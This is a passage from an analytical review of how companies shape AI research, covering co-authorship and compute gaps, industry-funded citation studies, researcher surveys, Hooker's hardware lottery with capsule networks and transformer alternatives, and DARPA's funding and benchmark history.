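The ratio stayed between about 0.23 and 0.37, or 0.33 and 0.47 after the adjustment for unclassified papers, which means far fewer mixed papers than random teams would produce. With a quarter of authors in companies, the formula expects 68% of four-author papers to be mixed. But people tend to write papers with nearby colleagues, so the ratio for researchers in Paris and Berlin would probably also be far below 1. The ratio shows no overall trend, so it doesn't support the claim that the divide is deepening. By the adjusted counts,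 about three-quarters of the 2025 papers with a company author also had a university author.

### How companies got ahead in computing power

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, reports that companies built 11% of the largest AI models, measured by number of parameters, in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. On 20 standard tests, companies, alone or with universities, held the best result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

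Industry's greater spending explains much of its share of computing power, papers and citations. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion and the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion. The company figure covers far more than research, so the gap in research spending is smaller, but it is probably still very large.

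Companies also lead when models are ranked by computing power rather than size. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 notable models, leaving out those that were notable only for having many users, because including them would have favoured companies. It called a model large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. University laboratories built about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies working alone built about 81% in 2022. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) likewise attributes almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs to industry.

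The gap is smaller in everyday research. Among papers at NeurIPS 2021, teams with company authors reported hardware that was, on average, about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware, but only about 30% of them had better equipment than the best-equipped university team. Universities can no longer build the largest models, but many of their researchers use much the same equipment as many company researchers.

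*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, treating deep learning's unexpected success in 2012 as a natural experiment. After 2012, large technology firms and elite universities, chiefly those ranked in the world's top 50, participated more in the main AI conferences, while less prestigious universities lost ground. This is some of the best causal evidence on the compute divide, but it concerns who takes part in AI research, not which topics they study.

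### Whether the compute divide pushes universities out of topics

Besiroglu and colleagues counted words such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 25 areas of machine learning, published between 2012 and 2021. When the number of these words in an area rose by 10%, the share of papers written only by university authors fell by 1.73%. The fall was 2.43% in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and 2.76% in language modelling.

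This is consistent with universities withdrawing from an area as research there becomes expensive, but company papers may also just use more of these words. As an invented example, suppose company abstracts contain 0.6 compute words on average and university abstracts 0.3. If companies enter an area for commercial reasons and their share of papers rises from 20% to 40%, the average number of compute words rises from 0.36 to 0.42, or by 17%, even though no university researcher has left and nobody's work has become more expensive. In the actual data, compute words grew by 33% in company abstracts and only 17.8% in university ones, so some of the correlation could easily arise this way. Comparing compute words within university papers alone would help to rule this out. Universities could also be publishing more papers in an area while their share falls, if companies are increasing their output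 even faster.

University researchers can keep working on an expensive subject by using models that companies release. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3% of the conference's papers. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that such a model can set standards that keep competing designs from developing. This could plausibly produce a monoculture of methods, because thousands of people can study a free model without anyone training a different kind. But a free model also lets poorer laboratories work on questions they would otherwise have to drop, and counting BERT papers can't show which effect is larger.

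Companies don't always release the code for models they publish papers about. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, 81% of the all-university teams released their code, while a regression implies a rate of about 49% for all-company teams. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.035).

The compute divide might make research broader. If university researchers can't afford to train large models, some of them will work on cheaper methods that companies neglect. Besiroglu and colleagues report a shift towards research that needs less compute. In that case, giving every university a large computing cluster could draw researchers away from the alternatives and into the dominant approach. Grouping papers by sector doesn't show whether scarce computing power narrows or broadens the field, because that depends on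 what researchers do when they can't get it.

### Papers that companies pay for

Companies can also influence research by funding people they don't employ. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, focusing mainly on 2018 to 2022. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements, as recorded in the Scopus database, and classed any that were neither public nor non-profit as industry. This category is therefore broader than the "Big Tech" in the title.

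The share of papers with industry funding grew from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the share fell because companies had begun to bypass conferences. OpenAI and Meta, for example, published reports on major language models directly online. Gnewuch and Ruas also mention cost-cutting as a possible reason.

These percentages probably miss much of the research that companies do themselves. An employee of Google has little reason to thank Google for a grant. The *Science* article found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had a company co-author in 2020, more than three times the share with industry funding in the same year. The two studies used different sets of conferences, but many papers from company laboratories must have ended up in the other two groups in this table:

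| Recorded funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Industry-funded papers have about twice the median citations of papers with public or non-profit funding. Klinger and colleagues found a similar advantage for papers with company authors. Both findings are hard to interpret, since better papers, popular topics or useful tools could all explain them. For example, many people who use PyTorch, Meta's machine-learning software, cite the paper that introduced it.

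Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. Group size alone could account for much of the gap between 12% and 4%. Each percentage is the group's h-index (the largest number h for which the group has h papers with at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. This percentage falls as a group gets bigger, even if its papers are equally good. Suppose that in every group a fraction 20/c of the papers has at least c citations. A group of 5,000 papers then has an h-index of about 316, or 6.3% of its papers, while a group of 25,000 has an h-index of about 707, or 2.8%.

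Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, which they interpret as funding accounting for 13.3% of the variation in citations. The correct share is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

### The small insularity effect

Gnewuch and Ruas also conclude that industry-funded research is increasingly insular and mostly cites other industry-funded research. If so, companies and the people they fund might be developing their own agenda with little input from anyone else.

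Their measure starts with the share of industry-funded papers' citations that go to other industry-funded papers. It then subtracts the average of that share across all three funding groups. The result was two percentage points. Because the average includes the industry-funded group itself, the measure understates the gap. If industry-funded papers give a share x of their citations to their own group, and the other two groups give it m on average, then

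x − (x + 2m)/3 = ⅔(x − m)

A score of two points therefore means that industry-funded papers cite industry-funded work about three points more than the other groups do, which is a small difference. The other two groups favoured work from their own group by larger margins, so industry-funded research was the least insular of the three by this measure. A relative measure might rank the groups differently, because differences in percentage points tend to be smaller for a small group. But these results don't support the claim that industry-funded research is an echo chamber.

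The evidence on breadth is similarly slight. In industry-funded papers, 77% of citations went to ten large fields, compared with 75% in papers with public or non-profit funding and 72% in unfunded ones. The ten appear to be the fields that industry-funded papers cite most, which would tend to raise that group's figure. Industry-funded papers also cited newer work, but only by about three months on average. These differences all suggest that industry-funded researchers read more narrowly, but they are too small to explain much narrowing in AI as a whole.

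A 2019 study of AI's links with other disciplines, by Morgan Frank and colleagues, found that industry was overtaking academia in published AI research and that the diversity of fields represented had declined, according to MIT Media Lab's summary. Both trends could stem from the success of deep learning, which relied on general methods and large datasets. This gave companies an advantage and made knowledge from fields such as linguistics seem less necessary. If so, disciplines would have dropped out of AI research even if companies had stayed away. AI research could also cover just as many topics with fewer disciplines involved.

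### What researchers report about their own constraints

If a lack of computing power were steering researchers away from the work they wanted to do, many of them should say so in surveys. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed AI researchers in the United States for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Their list of 31,066 contacts combined authors at leading conferences and journals with company staff in AI jobs. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, mostly in June 2022. If everyone on the list received an invitation, fewer than 2% responded.

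Among respondents, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy computing power. Respondents had also dropped or turned down projects more often because they lacked data or people than because they lacked compute.

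University and company respondents reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours (the number of specialised chips a project uses multiplied by the hours it uses them). This may be compatible with the fivefold hardware gap at NeurIPS, because a new data-centre chip does far more work in an hour than an old one, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that university researchers may use slower chips. University respondents were more likely than company respondents to report that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

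People choose projects that fit the compute they have, which limits the survey more than its response rate does. One respondent reported deliberately choosing projects that limited compute would not block, and added that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas". Someone who gave up training large models in 2018 may truthfully report in 2022 that compute rarely gets in the way. The survey can't show whether this researcher is part of a healthy division of labour or was pushed out of that work by unequal access to compute. Still, 43% of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, although 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

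Heavy users of compute were a clear exception. They worried much more about future access, and those in universities worried most. Their concerns may be more relevant to safety research on frontier models than those of the average AI researcher, whose project might need only a few ordinary chips.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who study language technology. Of the 480 who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, which made them about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who met that condition. Of these 327, 77% agreed that private firms had too much influence over the direction of the field. The share was 82% among those in universities and 58% among those in companies.

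Universities employed 73% of the respondents and companies 22%, but agreement would still be about 70% with equal numbers from each. Self-selection is a bigger concern, because the team recruited partly through Twitter and personal networks, and people with a complaint may have been more willing to take part. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association.

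The same survey asked respondents to guess what their colleagues believed. A large majority rejected the idea that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents thought this idea was much more popular than it was. They also underestimated how many colleagues wanted more insights from neighbouring disciplines. Michael and colleagues point out that a young researcher may avoid an important topic because others seem not to value it. A field could then concentrate on an approach that most of its members privately doubt, and companies' publicity for large models could help sustain the misperception. The survey does not show that anyone changed topic because of these mistaken beliefs.

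A more recent survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence supports the same conclusion. According to HackSignal's *AI Researchers Challenge Industry's Compute-Heavy Path to AGI*, 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought scaling up current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities. A count of papers would miss this diversity of opinion. But the doubters may not be working on alternatives, since someone may expect language models to fall short of human abilities and still study them because they are useful.

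Surveys of AI researchers often have low response rates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives 15% for its own 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers and 4% for a larger survey by another team. The CSET and NLP surveys also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which the cost of leading models and the number of people studying them both rose sharply. Neither survey is a reliable guide to how many researchers lack compute today.

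### Whether working with companies changes what people study

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns that competition in research may suffer when a few firms hold the leading models. Companies don't hire or fund people at random, so testing this would require the before-and-after studies that Klinger and colleagues proposed.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, a 2021 study by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, used publication records to trace researchers who moved from universities to companies. Gnewuch and Ruas report that it found 25% of AI researchers at five top institutions had moved. Deep-learning researchers and people with highly cited papers were more likely to move. Compared with researchers who stayed, those who moved saw an initial rise in citations, which faded as they spent more time in industry.

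Citations measure influence, however, and a researcher can lose citations while studying more topics. The finding about who moves to industry is more useful here because selection alone could explain the differences between company and university papers. If companies mostly hire people who already work on deep learning, company research will look narrower than university research even if no one changes topic after being hired.

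The same before-and-after design would work for topics. For each researcher, calculate the diversity of topics in the years before and after the move, then subtract the change among similar researchers who stayed:

effect = (after − before, movers) − (after − before, stayers)

Suppose the topic entropy of researchers who join companies falls from 3.0 to 2.4 bits, while that of researchers who stay falls from 3.1 to 2.8. The movers lost 0.6 bits and the stayers lost 0.3, so the estimated effect of moving is a loss of 0.3 bits. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Someone who is about to join a company may already be dropping other subjects, so the analyst should check that the groups followed similar paths for several years before the move.

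When someone takes a company job, their pay, prestige and employer's priorities change along with their access to computing power, so even a well-run study of people who move couldn't isolate the effect of computing power. In the CSET survey, most university respondents did not name compute as a major factor that could make them go to industry, which suggests that it is often not the reason people leave.

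Public computing programmes offer a cleaner test of how scarce compute affects the range of research, because they have to turn applicants away. Canada's national research computing platform, for example, could meet only 20% of the demand for GPUs in the years before the *Science* article appeared. Where such a programme scores its applicants, an analyst could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be similar in most other respects. The unsuccessful applicants' later papers would show any change of topic. Scarce compute would have narrowed the field if they gave up a line of research that nobody else pursued, and broadened it if they took up neglected methods while the successful applicants all trained language models.

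## How available hardware decides which ideas succeed

The amount of computing power a researcher has limits the size of their experiments. The kind matters too, because a chip that runs one method quickly may run another slowly. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that this has often decided which ideas in computer science succeed. Hooker makes the case mostly through history, but the argument has roughly four premises:

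1. Researchers accept an idea once they have seen it work, and they can test it only on hardware and software that run it at a bearable cost.
2. Companies design chips for profitable uses. A new one typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so most researchers have to work with what exists.
3. A good idea that suits the existing machines badly can therefore look like a failure, while a worse one that suits them looks like a success.
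4. As manufacturers tailor chips to the dominant methods, other methods become relatively more expensive to try.

Hooker concludes that past successes and failures are a poor guide to which ideas are best, and that AI may be in the middle of another such lottery. The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is possible, but it is much less clear how often it happens.

### Neural networks before and after graphics chips

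Hooker's main example is deep learning. In the 1960s, researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each weight in a network. Researchers reinvented it twice, and by 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Most of the algorithmic parts were in place, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until decades later.

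Hooker blames much of this gap on the processors. A layer of a neural network multiplies a matrix of weights by a matrix of inputs:

Y = WX

If both matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, Y has a million entries, and each is a sum of 1,000 products. No entry depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units could calculate them all at once. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, has few such units. It is good at long sequences of varied instructions, and it fetches data from memory through a narrow channel, the von Neumann bottleneck. Hooker stresses the channel, but the shortage of arithmetic units probably mattered at least as much, because this multiplication uses each input number 1,000 times and a well-written program doesn't have to fetch the number again for each use.

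A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has far more arithmetic units than a CPU because drawing a video game scene means doing the same simple calculation for many pixels. In the 2000s, researchers began training neural networks on these chips. *GPTPU* (2021) credits intensive research on algorithms and compilers, along with programming tools such as Nvidia's CUDA, with turning GPUs into general-purpose processors.

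In 2012 Google used 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in images from YouTube. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) replicated some of Google's experiments on three servers with a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. The Register (2013) put the cost at around $1 million for Google's equipment and $20,000 for the GPU system. Hooker writes that the 2013 paper solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs, but this figure seems to describe one server and to count its two four-core processors as two cores.

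The GPUs were not enough by themselves. A GPU could process a training image in milliseconds, but copying the results to other machines over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds, so the team bought much faster networking hardware. Its first GPU code was also disappointing, running at 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of more than a trillion. Each neuron in the original neural network took input from a small patch of the image, so the weight matrix was mostly zeros and the team could not use the fast routines for dense matrices. Although the hardware lottery had favored their idea, Coates and colleagues had to alter it to suit the chip. They made whole blocks of neurons take input from the same patch, which turned the work into many small dense multiplications and raised the speed to between 700 and 890 billion operations per second on one type of GPU.

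### Languages for symbolic AI

Hooker makes a similar argument about software. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers took a symbolic approach, in which people write down knowledge as facts and if-then rules. The programming languages LISP and Prolog were well suited to such rules, and AI students had to master at least one of them. Writing a neural network in either was cumbersome. Most people who worked on networks used lower-level languages such as C++, and a wider range of tools appeared only in the 2000s. Hooker concludes that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the available tools well.

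Symbolic AI could equally have shaped LISP, rather than the reverse. John McCarthy designed the language in the late 1950s for AI research that manipulated symbols, so the two naturally fit together. A language can still keep newcomers on an established path even if it was created for that path. But GPUs are a better example of a hardware lottery, because their makers did not have neural networks in mind.

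### Why capsule networks ran badly on graphics chips

Hooker's modern example comes from *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019). Barham and Isard had worked on capsule networks, an image-recognition design that Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton had turned into a working system in 2017. Conventional networks tend to lose information about how the parts of an object are arranged. A capsule is a group of neurons meant to keep this information. Its output is a vector whose length gives the probability that a part is present and whose direction describes the part's position, size and orientation.

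Capsules for parts, such as a nose and a mouth, pass their output to capsules for wholes, such as a face. They do so through a procedure called routing by agreement:

1. Each lower capsule i predicts the output of each higher capsule j by multiplying its own output by a matrix: ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ.
2. Each higher capsule adds up the predictions it receives, using weights cᵢⱼ: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ.
3. A "squashing" function shrinks sⱼ to a length between 0 and 1 without changing its direction. The result is vⱼ.
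4. The weight cᵢⱼ rises if ûᵢⱼ agrees with vⱼ, as measured by their dot product. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, often three times in all.

Capsule routing does little arithmetic on a very large number of intermediate results. A small capsule network for handwritten digits has 1,152 lower capsules and 10 higher ones. For 100 images it makes 1.15 million predictions. In the original design each prediction consists of 16 numbers, and together they take up about 74 megabytes. Nvidia's P100 chip has 5.3 megabytes of on-chip storage, so it must repeatedly fetch the predictions from slower memory. Each time, it does only a few operations on each number, compared with the thousand or so that a large matrix multiplication allows. The rounds of routing must also run one after another, because each uses the weights from the previous one.

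*Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) measured how 12 small capsule networks ran on GPUs. On average, routing took 75% of the time needed to process an image. During routing on a P100 GPU, the arithmetic units were only 39% busy, while the units that load and store data were 86% busy. Processing more images at once, the usual remedy, did not help.

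Barham and Isard also ran into a software problem. Deep-learning software relies on kernels, small programs that engineers tune by hand for particular operations on particular chips. Nobody had written good ones for capsules, and tools for generating them automatically were unreliable. According to the Acolyer blog's summary of *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019), the best solution was to build the capsule operations out of existing ones, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Their capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the parameters of a conventional network, but *Learning with Capsules* (2022) reports that it ran significantly slower and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

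This was a handicap, but perhaps not a decisive one. If routing takes 75% of the time, a chip that did it instantly would make the whole network only about four times as fast. Zhang and colleagues' proposal, which moves the routing into the memory chips, was 2.4 times as fast as the GPU. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018), a Princeton student project, made training 2.2 times as fast with better kernels alone. Larger capsule networks may be slowed more, but a factor of two to four is small next to the fiftyfold difference in cost between Google's cat experiment and its replication.

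### Whether capsule networks lost on merit

Capsule networks had other problems. The best one reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, when leading conventional networks and transformers reached about 90%. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) tested five routing methods and found that they often did worse than connecting the capsules uniformly or at random. *Limitation of Capsule Networks* (Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2019) proved that a network using the standard routing methods cannot distinguish an input from its negative.

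Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, trained 121 versions of capsule networks to see whether capsules learn which parts belong to which wholes. The routing in the middle layers was almost fixed, although it should have changed from image to image. In one design with 16 capsules per layer, about ten in the fourth layer had stopped responding to anything. The researchers conclude that the central idea behind capsule networks is absent from the networks people have built.

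A faster chip would not have corrected these flaws, but it might have let researchers try more fixes. Peer and colleagues did find a fix for the flaw they identified. Capsule networks may have been a bad idea or an unfinished one. Hooker takes no position on this and uses them only to show how hard it is to try something unusual.

Failure alone doesn't show that an idea is bad, because a good idea also fails on the wrong hardware. To illustrate how much a failure should count against an idea, using invented numbers, suppose researchers give a new idea a 20% chance of being better than the dominant one.

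| | Suitable hardware | Unsuitable hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a better idea succeeds | 80% | 15% |
| Chance that a worse idea succeeds | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that the idea is better, given that it failed | 5% | 18% |

By Bayes' rule, a failure on suitable hardware is strong evidence against the idea, while a failure on unsuitable hardware lowers the original 20% only slightly, if at all. The hardware lottery is therefore a reason to distrust failures, but not a reason to think that any particular loser was better. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which criticizes the field's reliance on one design, accepts this point.

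Some ideas also fail to catch on even though they suit the hardware. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) discusses two features of biological neurons that artificial ones lack. Biological neurons fire in spikes only when their inputs change, which is hard to reproduce efficiently on standard chips. They also transform each input before adding it to the others, which in many cases would require changing only one line of code. Neither feature has become common. Hardware can't explain why the second has been neglected, so it may only partly explain why the first has.

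### How long deep learning had to wait

Deep learning eventually succeeded, so the harm in Hooker's main example was delay, which might have lasted longer without GPUs. Hooker writes that processor performance rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, or tenfold per decade. As a crude estimate, ordinary processors improving at that rate would have taken about 17 years to close the fiftyfold cost gap, so a university could not have run the 2013 experiment on them for $20,000 until around 2030.

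The true delay would probably have been shorter. Google had already trained its network on CPUs, and once the results looked promising, companies could have paid for thousands more CPUs or ordered special chips. In this case, large networks were already possible without GPUs, and GPUs made them affordable to more people.

Better hardware in 1990 might not have been enough for deep networks to succeed, because researchers also lacked large labelled datasets and some of the techniques that later made these networks easier to train. Hooker accepts that a breakthrough needs many things to go right at once and can fail if any one is missing. So nobody can say how much of the delay in deep networks' success was due to hardware, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines.

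Researchers can return to a neglected idea only if someone remembers it. A few researchers kept working on neural networks while they were unpopular. By contrast, Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in the 1830s but never completed it, partly because he could not get parts that were precise enough. No continuous line of work led from Babbage to modern computers, and engineers rediscovered ideas such as conditional branching a century later.

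### The bitter lesson, and who shapes the hardware

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, interprets the same history differently in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that general methods that make good use of growing computing power, above all search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a problem. The main examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, deep learning won on merit rather than luck, because it kept improving as computing power became cheaper. Capsule networks have a theory of human vision built in, so Sutton would probably expect them to lose.

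Sutton and Hooker can both be right. *The Bitter Lesson* explains why learning tends to beat hand-built knowledge, but cheaper computing power helps some learning methods more than others. GPUs made matrix multiplication much faster, but did much less for methods that access memory irregularly or have to proceed step by step.

Researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges them to write algorithms for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available, which also helps create a market for them. Manufacturers respond to demand. In 2016, Google announced a chip specialised for matrix multiplication, and *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that all major CPU and GPU makers now include special instructions for it.

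But those manufacturers were responding to a method that had already succeeded. According to Hooker, a chip makes economic sense only if people will use it for more than three years, so designers favor established techniques. Unpopular methods do get chip designs. *CapsAcc* (2018), for example, proposed a chip for capsule networks only a year after the first working capsule network. But turning such a proposal into a product costs tens of millions of dollars. In practice, researchers have much more influence on hardware once their approach is popular.

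### Alternatives to the transformer

The transformer, the design behind most large language models, relies mainly on large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very well. If hardware matters as much as Hooker thinks, rival designs should succeed mainly after someone has reworked them for the same chips. The history of state-space models fits this prediction. These models process a text in order and update a running summary of fixed size, so their computation grows in proportion to the text's length, whereas part of a standard transformer's computation grows with the square of the length.

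Updating a summary one step at a time uses a GPU inefficiently. In *Mamba* (2023), Albert Gu and Tri Dao described a way to process many steps in parallel while keeping the summary in the chip's fastest memory. In 2024 they reworked the design so that most of its arithmetic became matrix multiplication, which made its central layer two to eight times as fast. Companies have since combined such layers with parts of the transformer. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) gives Jamba and Qwen3-Next as examples of hybrids in use.

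Designers of other alternatives to the transformer also adapt their models to available hardware. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a model called SEAD, which remains an ordinary convolutional network during training so that GPUs can run it quickly. Even the transformer doesn't fit current chips perfectly, so *LENS* (2026) replaces two of its operations that the chips' matrix units can't perform directly.

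Text diffusion is a less convincing example. A diffusion model writes by filling in or revising many words at once instead of adding them one by one. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that researchers may neglect this approach because chips are optimised for transformers. But many text diffusion models, such as LLaDA (2025), use a transformer. Working on many words at once also lets a chip use each weight more times per fetch, which should suit a GPU. If something is holding text diffusion back, it is more likely to be the quality of the results or software written for models that produce words in order.

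These cases support Hooker's view that ideas have to fit the available chips, but they also suggest that a good team can sometimes adapt an idea to the chips within a few years. Nobody knows how many ideas could not be adapted, because a design that runs too slowly to test rarely leads to a well-known paper.

Hooker has since questioned whether more computing power still brings reliable gains. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker observes that small models such as Llama-3 8B now outperform much larger ones, including BLOOM 176B and Falcon 180B (the numbers are billions of parameters). But Llama-3 8B trained on about 40 times as much text as BLOOM, so its training took nearly twice as much computation despite its smaller size. Falcon is better evidence that a model can do better with less computation, because its training took about five times as much as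 Llama's. If better data and training methods can make up for a fivefold disadvantage in computation, an idea that runs a few times slower on a GPU may still have a chance. However, the companies with the most computing power still build the strongest models.

### From chips to model access

Part of Hooker's argument applies directly to frontier models. A researcher can try an idea only if everything the experiment needs is available, whether that is a suitable chip or a particular model. Refusing access to a model is like the unsuitable hardware in the table, but worse, because a refused experiment produces no results. The original 20% should therefore not change.

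Poor hardware tends to slow research rather than stop it. People who believed in neural networks in the 1990s could still train small ones on ordinary processors. A safety researcher who needs a particular unreleased model has no similar alternative if the one organization that controls access refuses.

Access brokers differ from the hardware lottery in one important way, in that they choose the winners deliberately. Nvidia sold its chips to gamers, and any buyer could run whatever they liked on them, whereas a broker reads proposals and decides which ones get access. This could well be an improvement, because a broker can recognise a promising idea that the chip market would ignore, and can reverse a bad decision in days, while a new chip takes years to develop.

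A group that allocates computing hardware will tend to give too little to the ideas it underrates. When GPUs were becoming powerful, many AI researchers thought neural networks had little future, but gamers bought the chips regardless of what those researchers thought. If a panel of leading AI researchers had controlled the supply in 2000 and given it to the proposals it rated highest, people working on neural networks might have received very little.

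## How shared benchmarks and one dominant funder shaped AI research

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, is a partial precedent for the imagined panel that controls everyone's hardware. It was the main source of money for AI research from the 1960s to the 1980s. At first it let a small circle of researchers decide what was worth studying. From the late 1980s it instead set tasks and paid for measurable progress on them. Researchers call such a fixed task, with its dataset and score, a benchmark.

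Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this history using 45 interviews, archives, and 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They argue that benchmarks got AI research out of a dead end and made it extraordinarily productive, but also helped turn it into a monoculture devoted to ever-larger deep-learning models.

### Grants with few conditions

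J. C. R. Licklider, who directed the agency's computing programmes from 1962 to 1964, wanted to fund people rather than projects. In 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million (more than $20 million in 2023 dollars), and much of it went to Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. It then made similar grants every year to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems (programs that reason from hand-written rules), recalled that there was an "in" group and an "out" group, and that students of Minsky and a few others were in. Twenty or thirty grant holders would meet for a few days to help the agency plan its next year or two of projects.

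DARPA had few ways to check the results. According to a history the agency commissioned, its programme managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to assess the work. Grant holders avoided embarrassing one another in front of them, so the managers watched the speakers for signs of nervousness. In the early 1970s researchers had to show that their work was relevant to the military, but Feigenbaum said DARPA's staff found their attempts ridiculous and wrote the justifications themselves.

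It is less clear that this arrangement narrowed research, because members of the circle disagreed deeply. John McCarthy wanted machines to reason by formal logic, Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to imitate human problem-solving. Nobody had an accepted way to decide between these approaches, so the rival schools developed side by side and mostly ignored one another, which can limit progress even in a diverse field.

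All of these approaches were symbolic, however, and neural networks fared badly. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a harsh book proving that the simple neural networks of the time could not solve certain problems. Interest in neural networks didn't recover until the late 1980s. Koch and Peterson write that Minsky resented the publicity that Frank Rosenblatt, the main advocate of neural networks, was getting. They don't show that DARPA turned down proposals on neural networks, and since the proof was correct, some researchers would have left the field anyway.

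Speech recognition shows more clearly how much a few opinions can matter when there are few funders. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote a letter comparing the field's appeal to investors with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. His criticism largely ended funding for computational linguistics until 1986, apart from one more attempt between 1972 and 1975.

### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

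Expert systems attracted heavy investment until the late 1980s, when they performed worse than advertised and companies and government cut their spending on AI. Speech recognition had been short of money for much longer. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would run their programs on recordings they had never seen, and the team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. All teams had to share their methods.

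Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, with two systems. A team at Carnegie Mellon entered one built on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and calculates which words most probably produced a given series of sounds. The statistical model won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams joined.

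Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists who preferred theory had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". A panel of those linguists would probably have rejected BBN's proposal. DARPA still chose the task, the data and the scoring method, so power over the field was no less concentrated than before. But a researcher with a poor reputation could now win by doing better on a test. The contest also revived research on a topic that Pierce's opinion had helped to shut down.

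Benchmarks soon spread to document search and computer vision, and conferences and companies began to run their own. As a result, researchers lost some of their freedom to choose problems and gave less attention to qualities other than accuracy. Early machine-learning papers, for example, often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that could learn from little data. Tables that listed only accuracy largely replaced these plots.

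Yet AI research had no monoculture for 25 years after the first contest. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular at different times. With small datasets and slow computers, they were all reasonably competitive. Benchmarks alone therefore can't have caused the monoculture that Koch and Peterson describe.

### What happened to rival methods after 2012

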